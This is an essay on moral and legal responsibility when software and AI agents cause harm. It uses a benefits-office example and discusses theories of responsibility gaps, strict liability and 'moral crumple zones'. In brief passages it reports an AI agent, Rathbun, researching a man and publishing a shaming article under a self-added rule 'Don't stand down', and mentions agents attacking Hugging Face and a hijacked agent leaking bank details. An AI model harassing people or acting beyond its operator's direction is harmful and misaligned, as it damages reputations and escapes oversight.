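People can know exactly what each person did and still disagree about whether anyone is responsible. Suppose the benefits office adopts a rule that it will stop payment on any flagged claim unless two reviewers both object. Both reviewers read the family's file, see the two addresses and realise that the score is probably wrong, but neither objects.

| | Second reviewer objects | Second reviewer stays silent |
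|---|---|---|
| **First reviewer objects** | Payment continues | Payment stops |
| **First reviewer stays silent** | Payment stops | Payment stops |

Under one test of responsibility, a person is responsible for a harm only if they could have prevented it whatever anybody else did. The first reviewer could not, because her objection would have failed if the second reviewer had stayed silent, and the second was in the same position. Nobody is therefore responsible under this test for stopping the family's money.

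*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (Jiang and Naumov, 2025) applies this test to a real procedure with the same structure. In many American states, a prisoner on death row can receive clemency only if a board and the governor both support it. Suppose both decline, the state executes the prisoner, and DNA evidence later proves the prisoner innocent. Neither the board nor the governor could have guaranteed that the prisoner would live, so by this test there is a responsibility gap.

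Under the other test, which Porter and colleagues use for causes, something is a cause if it was a necessary element of a set of conditions sufficient for the outcome. The office's rule and the first reviewer's silence were together enough to stop the payment, whatever the second reviewer did. Without that silence, nothing left in the set would stop the payment, so the silence was a necessary element and therefore a cause. By the same reasoning, the second reviewer's silence was also a cause.

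In *Voids or Fragmentation*, Braham and van Hees build a test of responsibility on this idea by adding two conditions. The person must be able to act on purpose and tell right from wrong, and must have had an alternative that made them less likely to contribute to the outcome. Each reviewer had such an alternative, because an objection could never have helped to stop the payment. Both are therefore responsible.

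This is the better verdict. If the test of individual prevention were right, two people could escape responsibility for a wrong by making sure they both committed it. The test even excuses a reviewer who is the only one to stay silent. If the first reviewer had objected while the second, choosing at the same time, stayed silent, the second reviewer's silence would have been the only thing that stopped the payment. Yet the second reviewer could not have guaranteed beforehand that the payment would continue.

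The prevention test can also go wrong by assigning responsibility to someone few people would blame. Jiang and Naumov describe how Naumov's uncle braked for a yellow light and a lorry behind him, too heavy to stop, hit his car and broke the uncle's neck. The uncle is responsible under the test because he could have avoided the collision by driving on, while the lorry driver could have done nothing at that moment to avoid it. Jiang and Naumov specifically call this *counterfactual* responsibility, a useful measure of who had the power to prevent something.

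Braham and van Hees avoid some of these results by assuming that everyone knows the relevant facts and that every alternative open to a person is reasonable. Two caseworkers with 200 files each would not meet those assumptions, and their silence might well be excusable.

It also matters whether the reviewers are people. If the second reviewer is a program, its silence is still a cause, but under Braham and van Hees's first condition it is not responsible unless it can tell right from wrong. This does not excuse the first reviewer, since her own silence was enough to stop the payment. If both reviewers are programs, nobody at that stage is responsible, and the inquiry has to turn to whoever put them there. Jiang and Naumov suggest that, for now, responsibility for what artificial agents do should probably pass to their owners and manufacturers.

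### Which rules leave gaps

Suppose the office reverses its rule, so that either reviewer can save a payment by objecting. If both stay silent, both are responsible under the prevention test, because each could have prevented the harm alone. Jiang and Naumov call this *diffusion*. They regard it as a fault in a procedure too, because each person can blame the other, and people often don't step in when they see that somebody else could.

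Braham and van Hees proved that an office cannot have a rule that always leaves somebody responsible without giving something up, though it might reasonably want such a rule. They call a case in which nobody is responsible for an outcome a *void*. Both silent reviewers are responsible under their test, but voids can still occur under it. Suppose two friends agree to meet but forget to say whether at the station or the café. Each is equally likely to go to either place, and they go to different ones. Each is responsible for where he went, but neither is responsible for their failure to meet, because neither had a choice that would have made it less likely.

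Responsibility is *fragmented* when people are responsible for different features of the same outcome. Braham and van Hees describe a committee that has to appoint an economist. Ben and Alice both study voting, while Charlie works on economic statistics. The vote is a three-way tie, which the chairman breaks in favour of Ben. A member who voted for Alice is partly responsible for the appointment of someone who studies voting, because that member helped to produce the tie and could have voted for Charlie. That member is not responsible for the appointment of a man, because Alice was the only woman. A member who voted for Charlie is partly responsible for the appointment of a man, but not for the appointment of someone who studies voting. Only the chairman is responsible for both features.

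According to the theorem, every procedure in a large class has at least one of three properties: one person can force any outcome, voids are possible, or responsibility can be fragmented. An office that will not tolerate voids must therefore either let one person force any outcome or accept that responsibility can be fragmented.

Dividing responsibility seems by far the least bad of these options. The manager can answer for the threshold, the contractor for how the model handles old records, and the caseworker for the glance, if it was careless. This is close to what Thompson recommended. But the family may have to complain to three people, each of whom can truthfully say that others were responsible for the rest.

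Making people act in turn is another way to remove responsibility gaps. Jiang and Naumov imagine a dance team, Ann, Bob and Charles, which the organisers will disqualify unless a woman and a man arrive in costumes of the same colour. They dress separately and turn up in red, white and blue. None of them could have guaranteed a match, so nobody is responsible under the prevention test. If Ann chooses first and the men can see her choice, either man can match her, so both are responsible if neither does. If the men choose first, Ann can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible for a failure, which makes this the best order.

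This does not work for the two reviewers. If the first reviewer stays silent, the second cannot save the payment. The first could not have guaranteed the payment either, since the second might have stayed silent after an objection. In *Higher-Order Responsibility* (2025), Jiang and Naumov point out that by objecting, the first reviewer would have given the second the power to save the payment, and the second would have been responsible if the payment still stopped. The first reviewer could therefore have ensured that somebody would be responsible if the money stopped. They call her *second-order* responsible, meaning responsible for the fact that nobody is responsible.

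Their everyday example is an academic conference at which nobody reviews a paper. If the chair assigned the paper to a reviewer, that reviewer is responsible. If the chair assigned it to nobody, the chair is responsible for the fact that no reviewer is responsible. If the chair fell ill and nobody arranged a replacement, responsibility has to be sought another level up. They prove that if n people each act once, in a fixed order and knowing what those before them did, someone is responsible at level n or below, as long as some combination of choices would have avoided the harm.

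The theorem is encouraging, but it identifies a responsible person partly because it uses a looser definition of "responsible". In the case of the two silent reviewers, it singles out the first only because she acted first, although both saw the same error and said nothing. The idea is more persuasive when the person at the higher level designed the procedure, like the manager who left caseworkers two minutes for each file.

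Jiang and Naumov also show that gaps are hard to detect. Proving that a procedure has none means checking that *for every* combination of choices that ends in harm, *there is* somebody who had a choice that would have prevented the harm *for every* possible choice by the people after them. Problems with this pattern belong to a class called Π₃, and this one is as hard as any in the class, so a quick general method is very unlikely to exist. Thirty people with two choices each can produce 2³⁰ combinations, or more than a billion. Oddly, checking that a procedure has neither gaps nor diffusion is easier, by this classification, than checking for gaps alone. An office procedure with four stages can be checked by hand, but a system in which hundreds of software agents hand work to one another may be too large for anyone to certify.

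### Machines that learn in use

The two reviewers knew the rule and saw the error. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, was interested in people who cannot know what their machine will do. His argument, slightly simplified, has five steps:

1. It is fair to hold someone responsible for what a machine does only if they had enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
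2. With an ordinary machine, somebody has this control. The operator has it while the machine behaves as the manual describes, and the manufacturer answers for any departure from the manual.
3. A machine that learns in use changes the rules by which it acts, so neither its manufacturer nor its operator can predict what it will do in a particular situation.
4. Therefore neither of them has enough control, and nobody else has either.
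5. Therefore it is not fair to hold anyone responsible for what such a machine does.

A candle illustrates the second step, even though it has no written manual. If a man burns his house down with an ordinary candle, he is at fault because everybody knows that candles can start fires, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is to blame.

Matthias then describes a lift in an office tower that learns from the building's traffic. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an expensive meeting. The manufacturer can say that the lift has altered its own program since the sale. It may be possible to prove that waiting times will improve in the long run, but not to predict what the lift will do for a particular passenger on a particular afternoon. Such errors are not defects in the usual sense, because a machine that learns by trial and error has to make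 some.

The scoring model in the benefits office does not fit the argument, because it stopped learning before the office bought it. The contractor could have looked for its error about the family by testing it on claims with mismatched addresses. Rathbun fits much better, because OpenClaw keeps an agent's character in a text file that the agent can edit. Rathbun's file contained the line "Don't stand down", and The Shamblog reports that the operator did not know when that line was added or changed. If the agent wrote it, the attack on Shambaugh followed from a rule that no person had given the agent.

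Human supervision is not always a remedy, because some machines are too fast to supervise. Matthias notes in a later chapter, *From coder to creator*, that they may also have better sensors and memory than the people watching them.

In *The Start Button Problem*, Calderonio (2025) imagines a car factory that runs by itself once a person has pressed a button. Normally it builds the car in the blueprint, and the person who pressed the button is responsible for that car. One day a part is missing, and instead of stopping, the robots make a substitute from other parts and produce a car that nobody designed. Calderonio denies that the robots decided to do this, since they were carrying out a program that already provided for adapting and, unlike an animal, could not have refused to start.

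The example shows that a chain of events involving a machine leads back to a human choice. Matthias did not dispute this, but he denied that the human had enough control. Calderonio concedes that it may be too much to hold the person at the button entirely responsible for the improvised car. Parents also start something they cannot predict, and people do not blame them for everything their adult children do. Whether someone who starts a machine deserves blame for its errors also depends on what that person knew.

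**The risk was foreseeable.** This reply adds knowledge of the risk, which the appeal to the start button lacks. The lift company could not have known that the executive would be stranded that afternoon, but it knew that a lift learning by trial and error would strand somebody. Nyholm's example of a dangerous device that works at random makes the same point. Matthias himself provides the best evidence for this reply, because he insists that errors are unavoidable in such machines, and people can foresee, at least in general terms, what they know to be unavoidable.

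Matthias answers in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for *selling* such lifts without a proper warning, but that this differs from being responsible for what one lift does. He adds elsewhere that society may accept a risky technology because its benefits outweigh its risks. The distinction is real, but it gives up most of what people want from the word "responsible". If the family learned that the office had knowingly installed a system that would cut off some honest claimants, had not told them and had no quick way to put it right, they would have someone to blame. Hearing that the blame was for installing the system, not for this particular suspension, would hardly comfort the manager.

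**Gaps are rare, or do not matter.** Some harms are nobody's fault, and people have always lived with them. In an example from Matthias, a technician on Earth is steering a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take 20 minutes to arrive, and it falls into a hole. Nobody is to blame, and society bears the loss. Matthias then changes the example so that the vehicle steers itself by what it has learned about the terrain, and it falls into a hole again. But if the first loss was bad luck, it is hard to see why the second should threaten anybody's moral framework.

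In another of Matthias's examples, a robot dog learns that galloping saves its battery and runs into a small child. A critic can argue that this case leaves no responsibility gap, in which blame is due but there is nobody to receive it. If somebody was careless, perhaps by selling a robot that could teach itself to gallop around a flat, that person is to blame. If everyone took proper care, the collision was an accident, and nobody seems to deserve blame for it. Calderonio lists the philosopher Peter Königs, along with Daniel Tigard, among those who reject the gap. Königs argued in 2022 that people who believe in such gaps need to say more about when they occur and why anyone should worry about them.

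The dilemma works well for the robot dog but less well for a machine whose conduct looks deliberate. Sparrow's aircraft bombs soldiers who are trying to surrender. Rathbun looked into a man's history and wrote an article to shame him. A person who did these things would be blamed for murder or malice, but the people behind the machine may have been careless at most, and blame for carelessness seems too small for the wrong.

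This is the strongest version of Matthias's worry, though the mismatch between fault and harm also occurs without machines. A driver who glances at a phone for two seconds is equally at fault whether the car hits a cyclist or nothing, and if the cyclist dies, that fault is far too small for the death. Most people accept this without assuming that someone else must also be guilty. Rathbun's case is different only if the agent did something malicious, rather than just producing what a malicious person would have written. There is no good evidence of malice, so if the operator told the truth, there is probably only carelessness to blame.

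Matthias's concerns seem to have changed. The Irish Times (2023) reports his view that closing the responsibility gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple, and rich people "who can afford to ignore every rule". That sounds like a complaint that the people responsible can't be held to account, which is a different problem from no one being responsible.

### Can a text or a deed be authorless?

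If the operator told the truth, no human chose any sentence in the attack on Shambaugh, and one could conclude that it had no author. In a 1969 lecture, the French philosopher Michel Foucault had already distinguished writing a text from being its author. He said that an anonymous notice on a wall has a writer but not an author. He also suggested that texts came to have authors partly because authorities wanted somebody to punish for them. If he is right, an author is a person whom a society holds responsible for a text, and a society can decide whether a given text needs one.

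Britain's Copyright, Designs and Patents Act of 1988 defined a computer-generated work as one with no human author, then treated the person who made the arrangements necessary to create it as its author. Under that rule, Rathbun's operator would be the author of the attack without having written any of it. By contrast, many scientific journals have refused since 2023 to list AI programs as authors, because an author must be able to take responsibility for the work. These journals require a person to accept the role of author before publication, rather than assigning it to someone afterwards.

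The opposing view is that words without an author are not really a text, because words mean something only when somebody means something by them. If a crack in the ceiling happens to spell HELP, nobody takes it as a call for help. Rathbun's article is a difficult case for this view. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw online took the agent's side. Those readers understood the accusations and believed them, and the damage to his reputation would have been the same whether or not anyone had meant them. A defender of the view could reply that the agent meant them. On List's account of agency, it may have been pursuing a goal, and something can be an author in that thin sense without being a fit target for blame. If we reject that reply, it is simplest to accept that a text can defame somebody even if it has no author.

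An authorless deed is much harder to make sense of. The two friends' failure to meet has no author, but nobody would call it a deed, since it only resulted from two separate choices. A deed is something somebody does, so if nobody did it, it was an event or an operation. When a deed seems to have no author, often somebody did something slightly different from what people first suppose. If a newspaper editor prints every letter unread and one is libellous, the editor didn't write the libel but certainly published it. Rathbun's operator gave the agent a blog and told it to post often and not to ask. The sentences may have had no author, but the operator published them unread.

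The notice the family received is the same kind of text. Nobody at the benefits office chose its wording or decided to leave out the two addresses. It reached the family because a manager had arranged for such letters to go out without anyone reading them first, and the family can ask the manager why.

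## Assigning responsibility without fault

Suppose the manager can show that the office tested the scoring model on thousands of old claims before using it, gave caseworkers plenty of time for each file, and had someone check a sample of the letters every week. The error happened anyway. Nobody was careless, but the family still went six weeks without money they were entitled to, and it would be strange to tell them that nobody owes them even an explanation.

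### How harmless acts add up

Anna knows only that the car is in the garage or Jill has taken it. Ben knows only that the car is not in the garage. Neither knows that Jill has the car, but anyone who knew both facts would. Floridi (2012), in *Distributed Morality in an Information Society*, argues that good and evil can arise in the same way. He later used the term *distributed moral action* for a good or bad outcome produced by interactions that are each morally neutral or too slight to matter.

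Many of his examples have good outcomes. Britain's Co-operative Bank issued credit cards linked to charities, and gave the linked charity 25p for every £100 a customer spent, plus small sums when customers opened and used their accounts. Buying £100 of groceries is morally unremarkable, but the cards linked to Oxfam raised £3 million between 1994 and 2007. Harm can build up in the same way. A herder who adds one animal to a shared pasture does little damage, but if every herder does it, the pasture is ruined.

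*Faultless responsibility* (Floridi 2016) explains that ordinary ethics has trouble with such outcomes because it concentrates on what people intend, and people can intend an act without intending its effects. In Davidson's example, turning on the light alerts a burglar, though I meant only to turn on the light. Likewise, if Alice means to do *a*, Bob means to do *b*, and *a* and *b* together cause *C*, it does not follow that they mean to cause *C*. So if people are responsible only for what they intend, nobody is responsible for *C*, and punishing Alice or Bob for it would be no better than picking someone at random.

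Few people believe that responsibility always requires intention. John did not intend to hurt Mary, but he may deserve blame for not reading the sign above the treadmill button. Floridi's problem therefore arises only when nobody intended the harm and nobody should have foreseen it.

Floridi's own solution is to judge actions by what they do to whoever receives them, instead of starting from the agent's intention or the way the action was carried out. An observer who saw only that the family had money in May and none in June could tell that something bad had happened. But a drought can also leave a family without money, and nobody is responsible for a drought, so Floridi still needs a way to assign responsibility for the bad outcome to particular people.

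### Responsibility as back propagation

He takes his method from neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI. A neural network consists of many simple units arranged in layers. Each unit combines the numbers it receives and passes on the result, and the last layer produces an answer. If the answer is wrong, a procedure called *back propagation* works backwards through the layers, adjusting the connections between units to improve the next answer.

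Floridi treats a group of people and programs as a network of this kind. Past events go in, the members respond to them and to one another, and the outcome comes out. Who did what, and why, no longer matters. The members need only have some control over their own behaviour, interact with one another, and be able to learn from the results. Responsibility then travels backwards in five steps:

1. Identify the outcome.
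2. Identify the network of agents that caused it.
3. Treat every agent in the network, by default, as equally and fully responsible.
4. Correct the outcome.
5. Repeat until the outcome is acceptable.

An agent can escape the default by showing that it was not involved in the interactions that led to the outcome. Floridi adapts the default from *strict liability*, a legal rule under which someone must pay for damage even if nobody proves intention or carelessness. He assigns the responsibility to each member rather than to the group as a whole. He also hopes that the procedure will often be unnecessary. If everyone knows that all of them will be held responsible, and everyone knows that everyone knows it, they may restrain themselves and each other, which could prevent the harm.

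Floridi's third step does not follow from the comparison with a neural network. Suppose a single unit multiplies two inputs by two weights and adds the results, so that *y* = *w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂. If the correct output is *t*, a common measure of the error is *E* = ½(*y* − *t*)². Back propagation changes each weight in proportion to the derivative of *E* with respect to that weight, which is (*y* − *t*)*x*₁ for *w*₁ and (*y* − *t*)*x*₂ for *w*₂. With inputs of 0.9 and 0.1, the correction to *w*₁ is nine times as large as the correction to *w*₂. Engineers use back propagation because it calculates how much each connection affects the error, while Floridi's default does not account for such differences.

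### Three cyclists and four boats

Floridi illustrates the method with two rulings of the Dutch Supreme Court. Dutch traffic rules let two cyclists ride side by side if they endanger nobody. Delta, the news site of Delft University of Technology, gives cyclists much the same rule today and adds that riding three or four abreast is illegal. Floridi reports that in 1948, in a case where a third cyclist had joined a pair, the court held all three entirely responsible, not only the newcomer, because each could very easily have put the situation right, for example if one of the original pair had slowed down.

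The court had reached the opposite result about boats in 1931. Up to three boats were allowed to moor side by side on the river Merwede outside the harbours, and a fourth tied up next to them. The court held only the fourth responsible, because the other three had boats tied alongside and would have found it much harder to drop back.

Each boat was as necessary to the row of four as each cyclist was to the row of three, but the two cases differed in how easily those involved could end the situation. Floridi's exception for the uninvolved does not explain the ruling on the boats, since the first three boats were involved. He also suggests that, for cases in between, responsibility could be proportional to each agent's ability to avoid the outcome. That looks like a better general rule than the default, and it fits both rulings, but it reintroduces control, one of the usual conditions for blame.

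### The five steps in the benefits office

In the benefits office, the outcome is that an entitled family lost six weeks' money. The network includes at least these six:

| Agent | Contribution | Possible correction |
|---|---|---|
| Contractor | Built a model that reads mismatched addresses as a sign of fraud | Retrain it with more such cases |
| Scoring model | Gave the claim 0.86 | New weights, if the contractor retrains it |
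| Manager | Chose the threshold and the order of the steps | Have someone phone families before suspending them |
| Rules program | Stopped the payment | None that it can make |
| Notice-writing agent | Left out the addresses, so the family did not know what to correct | Different wording, if its instructions change |
| Caseworker | Let the suspension stand | Compare the addresses first |

By default, each is fully responsible. The office then makes the corrections, counts how many entitled families lose their payments the following month, and repeats this until the number is acceptable. Floridi deliberately leaves open what counts as acceptable. He notes that the same mechanism could turn a good outcome into a bad one, so an office that wanted to cut off more families could also use it.

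The family is a seventh candidate for the table. The databases disagreed only because the family had moved house, so it helped to cause its own loss, and the default makes it as responsible as the manager. Floridi could say that this is a clear case for overriding the default, but the family cannot show that it was uninvolved. The reason to excuse the family is that it did nothing wrong, but in this version of the story that reason would excuse everyone else too.

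For the programs, being responsible can mean little more than being something to correct. The contractor can compute derivatives for the scoring model and adjust its weights, which is literally back propagation. The rules program cannot learn, so it does not meet Floridi's own conditions, and only the manager can correct it. The computer scientist Thomas Hellström has compared retraining a system with rewards to praising or blaming it, but *Mind the Gap* (Goetze, 2022) compares it to retraining a badly raised dog.

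Using *responsibility* in this thin sense is harmless as long as nobody confuses it with the fuller sense. *Bringing AI to Autonomous Systems* (2026) gives the example of an agent with a built-in rule against running red lights. If the mechanism enforcing the rule fails, the failure is technical and not necessarily an ethical decision by the agent. Attributing responsibility to the agent cannot replace the accountability of those who built and deployed it. Floridi's default at least does not reduce anyone's share of responsibility.

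### Unfairness and caution

A caseworker who followed every instruction carefully might well object to being held as responsible as the manager. Floridi grants that this is reasonable and makes two replies. First, some harms are tragic, and people are responsible for things they could not have prevented. He cites the legal philosopher Tony Honoré, who held that intervening in the world is enough to make a person responsible for the result, even when it comes from bad luck. Second, in less tragic cases, a public announcement partly makes up for the missing intention. Dutch cyclists, for example, know, or ought to know, that all three of them will face a penalty.

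The announcement changes the case more than Floridi allows. A cyclist who knows the rule and sees a third rider draw level can slow down, so if she chooses to stay where she is, she is at fault in the ordinary way. The same is true of anyone who does nothing when the announcement gives them a real chance to prevent the harm. When it gives them no such chance, as with a caseworker who could not have spotted the error, Floridi has only the reply about tragedy. That reply may describe how the caseworker feels, but it does not show that anyone else is entitled to hold the caseworker responsible.

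Floridi also admits that resisting a bad policy is harder for some people than for others. A successful executive can challenge the boss or resign, while a young employee may not be able to afford to. This is a good reason to expect more of the manager than of the caseworker, though the default is to expect the same of both. He defends the scheme as realistic because people already blame presidents and chief executives for mistakes they knew nothing about, and he says that spreading responsibility over everyone relevant is less crude. But Thompson's complaint about blaming everyone collectively still applies, because a clerk who argued against a decision and then carried it out was involved in it.

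Floridi himself worries that making everybody fully responsible may also make everybody too careful. Some cyclists might stop riding in pairs, and an imprudent third rider could force a prudent one to leave. If using a common pasture even once made a herder fully responsible for its ruin, nobody would use it. His remedies include insurance, rewards for taking reasonable risks, and ordinary blame for anyone who behaves recklessly.

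How cautious the benefits office became would depend on which outcomes it held its caseworkers fully responsible for. A caseworker who is fully responsible for wrongful suspensions can stay safe by reversing every suspension, unless they are also fully responsible for undetected fraud, in which case no choice is safe.

### Moral responsibility or a scheme of incentives?

Floridi says that members of the network are morally answerable for the outcome, and so open to praise or blame. Elsewhere he says that the point lies in preventing evil and fostering good, "not in blaming or punishing agents". If only prevention matters, the scheme looks like a set of incentives.

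Floridi's scheme is not purely a system of incentives, because incentives alone would permit far more. Suppose the office found that it could reduce errors further by fining the caseworker's husband, who has never worked there. Someone who cared only about results would have no objection in principle, but Floridi's scheme excludes the husband because he did not contribute to the outcome. This limit is consistent with the passage Floridi quotes from the prophet Ezekiel, who rejected the proverb that children's teeth are set on edge because their parents ate sour grapes.

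But a rule can respect a moral limit without being about what anyone deserves. A pollution tax also falls only on those who pollute, and a factory that pays it isn't admitting wrongdoing. Floridi's scheme makes most sense as a way of giving people duties to prevent and repair certain harms. There may be excellent moral reasons to create this kind of role responsibility, but it doesn't give the family grounds to resent a careful caseworker.

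### Who should pay

Compensation, unlike blame, has a fixed total. If the family lost £600, six contributors cannot each owe it £600, because it would then receive £3,000 more than it lost. Strict liability usually avoids this problem by naming one liable party in advance, such as the operator of a nuclear plant, the keeper of an animal or the maker of a defective product.

Under Dutch traffic law, when a motor vehicle hits a pedestrian or cyclist, the vehicle's owner is liable by default, whoever was at fault, according to SWOV, the Dutch road-safety institute. The owner can avoid liability only by proving *force majeure*, which roughly means that the collision was beyond the driver's control. The rule exists because people on foot or on bicycles are much more likely to suffer serious injury. Although a cyclist's movements also help to cause a collision, default liability falls on the owner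 of the heavier machine.

A similar rule would require the benefits office to repay the family and cover any overdraft charges, without an inquiry into anyone's conduct. Corporate liability, in which an organisation pays for what its staff and equipment do, suits the family better than Floridi's arrangement because they can claim from a single organisation that has a budget to pay them. It might put less pressure on individual staff, who lose nothing when the office pays. The office can make up for that by changing staff procedures, which are more likely to be the problem than a caseworker's conscience.

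Goetze objects that strict liability solves the wrong problem. It settles who pays but not what we should think of that person, it varies between countries, and it has no equivalent of praise when a system does good. This is a fair criticism of anyone who presents liability as an answer to the moral question, but not of a law meant only to get the family its money.

Legal scholars have recently had to ask whether an "AI agent" could itself be liable. In law, an agent is someone who has agreed to act for another, as an estate agent does for a seller. In an article summarised in Legal Theory Blog's *McCullagh on Silicon Agents* (2026), Adrian McCullagh of the University of Queensland argues that "AI agent" is a functional label and not an accurate legal description. Because current AI systems are not legal persons, they cannot give legal assent, take on a duty of loyalty, hold property or bear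 responsibility. So an office that says "our agent made a mistake" has not named anyone the family could sue.

McCullagh is particularly concerned with systems that a criminal takes over. Suppose a hacker manipulates the notice-writing agent into sending families' bank details to a thief. The developer and the office are ordinarily liable only if their own conduct added to the risk, for instance through poor security. Even then, the hacker's crime may break the chain of causation between their conduct and the loss. Accident victims can sometimes ask a court to infer carelessness from the accident itself, but they must show that the defendant had exclusive control, which is hard after a hack. If nobody can find the hacker, the families may have no one to claim from.

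McCullagh's article therefore supports considering statutory strict liability or compulsory insurance. The European Union's revised Product Liability Directive is already a partial step in this direction, since it treats software as a product and security weaknesses as potential defects. Compulsory insurance seems especially suitable for hacking, because a careful office can do very little more to prevent it but can share the cost with other offices that face the same risk.

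Another proposal starts from medieval English law on animals. Farrar (2026), in *Who Is Accountable for the Acts of AI Systems?*, describes a "canine agentic framework" by Jordi Weinstock, Joshua Joseph and Jonathan Zittrain of Harvard. They sort AI systems by how risky they are and by whether a person or organisation can answer for them:

| | Someone can answer for it | Nobody can answer for it |
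|---|---|---|
| Lower risk | Pomeranian: a city's advice chatbot | Fox: a free model that thousands of developers have copied and altered |
| Higher risk | Pit bull: a system that ranks emergency-room patients | Wolf: a network of agents that earns money and creates more agents |

New York City launched the MyCity chatbot in 2024 to advise small businesses. It told owners that they could take a cut of their workers' tips and serve cheese that a rat had nibbled. Nobody at City Hall had written those answers, but under the framework the city would still have to correct them and compensate anyone they harmed. A pit bull's owner would also face closer regulation. Medieval communities placed animals in different categories, tolerating foxes and killing wolves. Farrar notes that these categories were practical ways to manage risk and assign responsibility, and implied no moral judgement.

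A program that can stop a family's income probably belongs with the pit bulls. The boundary between pit bulls and wolves is less clear. Farrar gives the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents as one version of the wolf scenario, but everyone knew whose agents they were. A company that loses control of its agent should still count as its owner, because the framework would reward carelessness if losing control turned a pit bull into a wolf. Rathbun also had an owner, but nobody could name them, so a rule that makes owners pay did not help Shambaugh.

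### Taking responsibility for what something else did

Goetze introduces vicarious responsibility with the example of an angry child who pours hot gravy into a cousin's lap at a family dinner. The parents did not do it and may not have been able to stop it, but everyone expects them to apologise, check that the cousin is unhurt and help clean up. If they only scolded the child and went back to eating, they would seem to have misunderstood something about being parents.

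*Making Sense of Vicarious Responsibility* (Glavaničová and Pascucci, 2022) separates the problem of defining this idea from the problem of justifying it. Goetze's earlier paper, *Moral entanglement* (2021), helps with the definition by distinguishing three things that "taking responsibility" can mean: accepting fault, assuming obligations and fulfilling them. The parents at the dinner can assume and fulfil the obligation to clean up without accepting fault.

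The justification is what Goetze calls *moral entanglement*. Sometimes it is unclear where a person's own agency ends and something else's behaviour begins. A child acts independently, but in ways the parents have spent years shaping. The contractor likewise chose the training data for the scoring model and decided when the training was finished. So the contractor, even if not to blame for the score of 0.86, has reason to do much of what a guilty person would have to do, including apologising, offering compensation, explaining the error and repairing the model.

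Goetze supports this with the philosopher Bernard Williams's example of a lorry driver who runs over a child. The driver was sober, alert and within the speed limit, and the child ran out without warning. A passer-by who saw the accident would be horrified, but the driver would also feel what Williams called *agent-regret*, because he was the one who hit the child. Williams thought this feeling normally includes a wish to make amends. We would try to persuade the driver that it was not his fault, but we might think less of him if he agreed at once.

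Sussman (2014), in *Is Agent-Regret Rational?*, asks whether the feeling makes sense. It involves something like self-reproach, and the driver has nothing to reproach himself for. One possible answer is that the driver can regret having killed the child, which he did, without believing that he did wrong. Whatever the right answer, a feeling that is appropriate in him does not license anyone else to accuse him. *Agent-regret, accidents, and respect* looks for better ways to respond to people in his position, and considers whether the law of compensation and restorative justice could recognise what such a person has done without blaming them for it. (Restorative justice brings together those who caused a harm and those who suffered it.)

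Goetze's account has the merit of describing something people already do. A weakness is that it measures entanglement by how central the connection is to a person's identity. A contractor who takes great pride in the scoring model would then owe the family more than one who considers it just another job. Goetze can reply that computing professionals have duties because of the work they do, however they feel about it. That is plausible, but then the professional role mostly explains the duties that entanglement was supposed to explain.

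The account could also be too convenient for organisations. In the original version of the benefits office case, the manager was at fault and could have avoided admitting it by apologising "despite not being to blame". Vicarious responsibility is appropriate when an inquiry has found no fault, but it should not replace the inquiry.

### Duties to explain

The family needs an explanation before it can know whether to blame anybody, so the duty to explain cannot depend on guilt. Officials in ancient Athens had to justify their conduct before a public assembly ten times a year, even if nobody suspected them of wrongdoing. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) mentions this practice in a survey of what scholars mean by accountability. Much of the literature describes accountability as a relationship in which one party gives an account, another questions it, and the questioner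 then reaches a judgement.

The judgement need not lead to a sanction. Cranefield and Oren list three other remedies: correcting the original error, compensating for the harm, and making sure it does not happen again. The benefits office could provide all three without finding anyone guilty, by restoring the six weeks' payments, covering the family's overdraft charges, and comparing the two databases before any future suspension.

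Cranefield and Oren also ask what a software agent would need to take part in such exchanges with people and other programs. It would have to recognise when it owed someone an account, and decide beforehand what information to keep. They note that people who expect to justify themselves often become more cautious about change and take fewer risks, but think that rational software designed to reason about accountability should not have this problem. But an agent can produce an account without accepting an obligation to the family, and the account may be wrong.

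If the family asks why the letter left out the two addresses, the office can give a more reliable answer than the notice-writing agent can. This requires the office to have kept the agent's instructions, the case file as it stood that day and a record of what the agent did, and a staff member to read them and reply.

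## How people assign blame when software is involved

A family that loses its payment will probably ring the office and get angry with whoever answers. If a caseworker answers, they take the blame, whether or not they deserve it. Researchers have studied who gets blamed in such cases by examining accidents, interviewing workers and running experiments.

### The crash of Air France Flight 447

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish compares the person nearest a failed automated system to the front of a car, which crumples in a crash to absorb the impact and protect the driver. She calls this person a *moral crumple zone* because they protect the technology by taking the blame for a failure they had little power to prevent.

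One of her cases is an Airbus flying from Rio de Janeiro to France that crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing all 228 people on board. Computers normally control this kind of Airbus and overrule any move by a pilot that would take it outside safe limits. On this flight, ice blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot cannot work without that measurement, so it handed control to the crew, and the computers stopped overruling unsafe moves.

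An alarm sounded, and one of the two junior pilots pulled back on his stick to climb. The plane slowed and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. Pilots recover from a stall by pointing the nose down, but he kept pulling back. When the other pilot tried to take over, one pushed forward while the other pulled back, and neither could feel through the controls what the other was doing.

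The angle of the wings to the air should have been about 3 degrees. It reached 41, so extreme that the computer rejected the reading as an error and stopped the stall warning. Whenever a pilot correctly lowered the nose, the angle returned to the range the computer accepted, and the warning sounded again. The plane hit the water four minutes and 20 seconds after the tubes froze.

French investigators listed several causes, including the crew's training and the feedback the plane gave them. American news reports focused on the pilots. CNN mentioned only in the second half of its story that Airbus already knew the tubes could freeze and had begun replacing them, though not yet on this plane. American regulations also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, and an autopilot counts as working properly if it gives the pilot a specified time to take over. The autopilot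 had met that standard, so under these rules only the crew could have failed.

Elish accepts that the pilots made a mistake, and getting out of a stall is basic flying. She objects that the reports treated the mistake separately from its background. The two junior pilots had spent most of their flying hours monitoring computers, and then had to fly by hand in an emergency. The people who designed that arrangement were less visible than the pilots.

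### Where blame collects and where it drains away

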